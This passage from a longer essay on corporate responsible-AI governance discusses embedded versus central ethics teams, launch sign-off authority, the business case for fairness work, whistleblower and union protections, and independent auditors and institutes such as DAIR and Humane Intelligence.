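Embedded staff hear about plans earlier, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that this helped staff choose their work according to the risks. Outsiders had more trouble getting access. One participant said product teams did not provide a test connection that matched what customers used, so the only way to audit the product properly was to write scripts that collected its outputs from outside.

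Companies that embed ethics staff in product teams lose a view of the whole company. Central teams had built registers of models, in some cases after finding that nobody fully understood a model because its developers had left. They also gave every product group the same set of measurements. When product teams settled ethical questions on their own, they sometimes duplicated existing work or fixed only the symptoms, and ethics staff had to redo the work.

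Central teams and embedded specialists also face different risks in a layoff. Suppose a company has 12 responsible-AI specialists, and every team in the company has an independent 10% chance of closure. If all 12 work in one central team, there is a 10% chance that the company loses everyone. If each works in a different product team, losing all 12 is almost impossible, but the chance of losing at least one is about 72%. The expected loss is 1.2 people in both cases. Embedding specialists makes the work less likely to disappear suddenly but more likely to shrink gradually, which people outside the company are unlikely to notice.

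Microsoft combined the two by having a central office and "champions" in product groups, but such an arrangement depends on how the champions' colleagues respond. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed such an effort at one technology organisation through interviews and about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions. The governance staff had prepared templates, training and step-by-step instructions. Data scientists mostly ignored them, and one skipped the sections on fairness and validation because she needed only the part about data sources. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company required it.

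The researchers then tried to interest such people with invented stories about harms that products like theirs might cause. In one, maintenance software delays repairs to a lift because few people use it, and the disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read vivid stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment measured attention and ideas, so it is unclear whether anyone would have changed a product. But it suggests that, in addition to forms, dispersed staff need a way to engage colleagues who do not already care.

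### Authority over launches

When sign-off is required, product teams have to deal with reviewers. Ahlawat and colleagues found that in companies with established reviews, product teams went through a responsible-AI check as well as checks for privacy, accessibility and security. The teams submitted risk assessments and test results, and senior leaders sometimes noticed selectively chosen data or asked how a team had evaluated its system. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch and leave others for a later release.

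Reviewers still had to compromise. On one generative-AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system. An ethics team with no formal role in the launch might not have won even those limits.

A sign-off also needs people who can do the review. Deng and colleagues found that some organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. And executives can withdraw the authority to sign off, as Meta did when it gave product teams the final decision on privacy risks.

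A reporting line to the board could make that harder, because executives would have to justify the change to the directors. Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards, which could include outside experts and would be modelled on the committees that approve medical and social research. Deng and colleagues report that these review boards are rare and often lack clear authority and funding. A company's own board can also change. Twitter's ethics team could not have appealed to the directors in November 2022, because Musk had already dissolved the board.

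European privacy law goes further and protects the post itself. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management, and may not dismiss the officer for doing the job. That rule would not stop a layoff for other reasons, but German law also requires an employer to have just cause to dismiss an officer whom it had to appoint. In the *Leistritz* case, a German company dismissed its officer in a reorganisation and moved the work to an outside provider. The German courts did not accept reorganisation as just cause, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could give its officers this extra protection. The AI Act creates no equivalent post for people who look for bias.

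### The business case

Where no law requires the work and staff have no veto, they usually argue that responsible AI is good for business. Deng and colleagues found that this argument works best when a customer asks for something specific. In two of the studies they reviewed, work on explaining models gained support once companies saw that customers wanted more transparent systems. Support from a salesperson who may lose a contract helps staff more than a general argument about reputation.

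But documents alone may satisfy customers. One team in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed filled in its responsible-AI templates after finishing the work, only to show clients that it had complied. Deng and colleagues cite several studies warning that heavy reliance on profit can reduce responsible AI to branding, with companies adopting fairness tools for public relations or choosing only the ethical practices that suit their business.

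The payments company is an example of how this happens even when managers are honest about the numbers. Its higher threshold spared 170 honest customers but added $40,000 in fraud losses, so the change covers its cost only if keeping each of these customers is worth more than about $235. The business case succeeds if the customers are wealthy but fails if they are poor and use their accounts for small payments, even though losing access to their money may hurt poor customers more.

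Small groups of users face the same problem. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues about a proposal to promote better local civic content on a social-media platform. The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not improve its main measures. In another case, executives wanted to make the platform more entertaining by showing less political and civic content of every kind, and ethics staff had to argue that some of it was valuable to society.

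### Whistleblowers and unions

Legal protection for whistleblowers depends largely on what they report. California's general law protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law. An analyst at the payments company who told a journalist about the gap between the two groups would have much weaker protection if that gap were lawful. Many of the harms that responsible-AI teams study are likewise lawful.

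California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. At developers of the most capable models, it protects staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This protection does not cover an employee who reports that a model gives worse medical advice to speakers of a dialect.

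The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. But a developer that never examines its hiring software for bias does not breach Article 10 until the Act's high-risk duties apply. Postponing those duties to December 2027 has therefore also delayed protection for employees who would report this failure, unless it breaks another law.

Two of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes that would let staff raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. It is still unclear how charities, journalists or other outside organisations would support whistleblowers. Such support matters because legal protection from retaliation may do little for someone who cannot afford a long legal case.

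Unions offer protection before a dispute reaches court, since a group of employees is harder to punish than one critic. Google workers announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, a month after Timnit Gebru's exit. It was a minority union, so Google had no duty to bargain with it. Google fired Margaret Mitchell about six weeks after the announcement. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but its protection is less certain for a campaign about harm to customers. It also excludes supervisors, who may have included Gebru and Mitchell, since both led a team.

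Employees have a more formal voice in some countries. In their review, Deng and colleagues describe a study of German practitioners in which the country's tradition of works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, helped to establish ethical frameworks. This is evidence that such councils can make ethics part of ordinary management, though Deng and colleagues do not say whether any council has stopped a company from cutting a responsible-AI team.

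### Institutes and auditors outside the companies

Some researchers have continued the work outside technology companies, which therefore cannot dismiss them. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021 with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. One of its early projects used satellite images to study how apartheid-era segregation persists in South African neighbourhoods. Google had no power to make DAIR withdraw the results. But a grant-funded institute depends on a few foundations, much as a company team depends on a few executives, and DAIR cannot inspect a company's private model without permission.

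After leaving Twitter, Rumman Chowdhury co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI systems, including bias bounties like the one she had organised at Twitter. At the DEF CON conference in August 2023, it helped run an exercise in which 2,244 people tested eight language models from different developers and produced more than 17,000 conversations. The exercise let outsiders test systems for many kinds of harm at once. But the developers had volunteered their models and decided afterwards what to fix, and participants did not know which model they were testing.

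Independent auditors can do much of what an internal team does if they have enough access. For example, the hiring-software company pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its system and let them see the source code. They found that it met the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The audit did not test whether the company's games predicted job performance, so the software could have met the rule and still been bad at choosing employees.

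The pymetrics researchers published their methods, which made these limits visible. Deng and colleagues still argue that evaluators paid by a company are not truly independent, because the company chooses which assessment to commission and controls the terms. New York City's law does not solve this problem, since employers choose and pay their own auditors.

Access is becoming harder to arrange because one company often builds its product on another's model. Deng and colleagues describe cases in which a company wants to audit a system for bias but lacks the sensitive data it needs, because a separate company that built the application holds that data. An auditor hired by either company might see only part of what matters. Ahlawat and colleagues propose laws that specify what access researchers get to certain high-risk systems and require companies to provide safe environments for testing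 them.

OpenAI's 2026 agreements with outside assessors show that a developer can allow closer inspection when it wants to, but they do little for researchers who study discrimination. Even with the same access, an outside auditor could measure and publish the payments company's 6% error rate. The company would still need employees with the time and authority to retrain the classifier.
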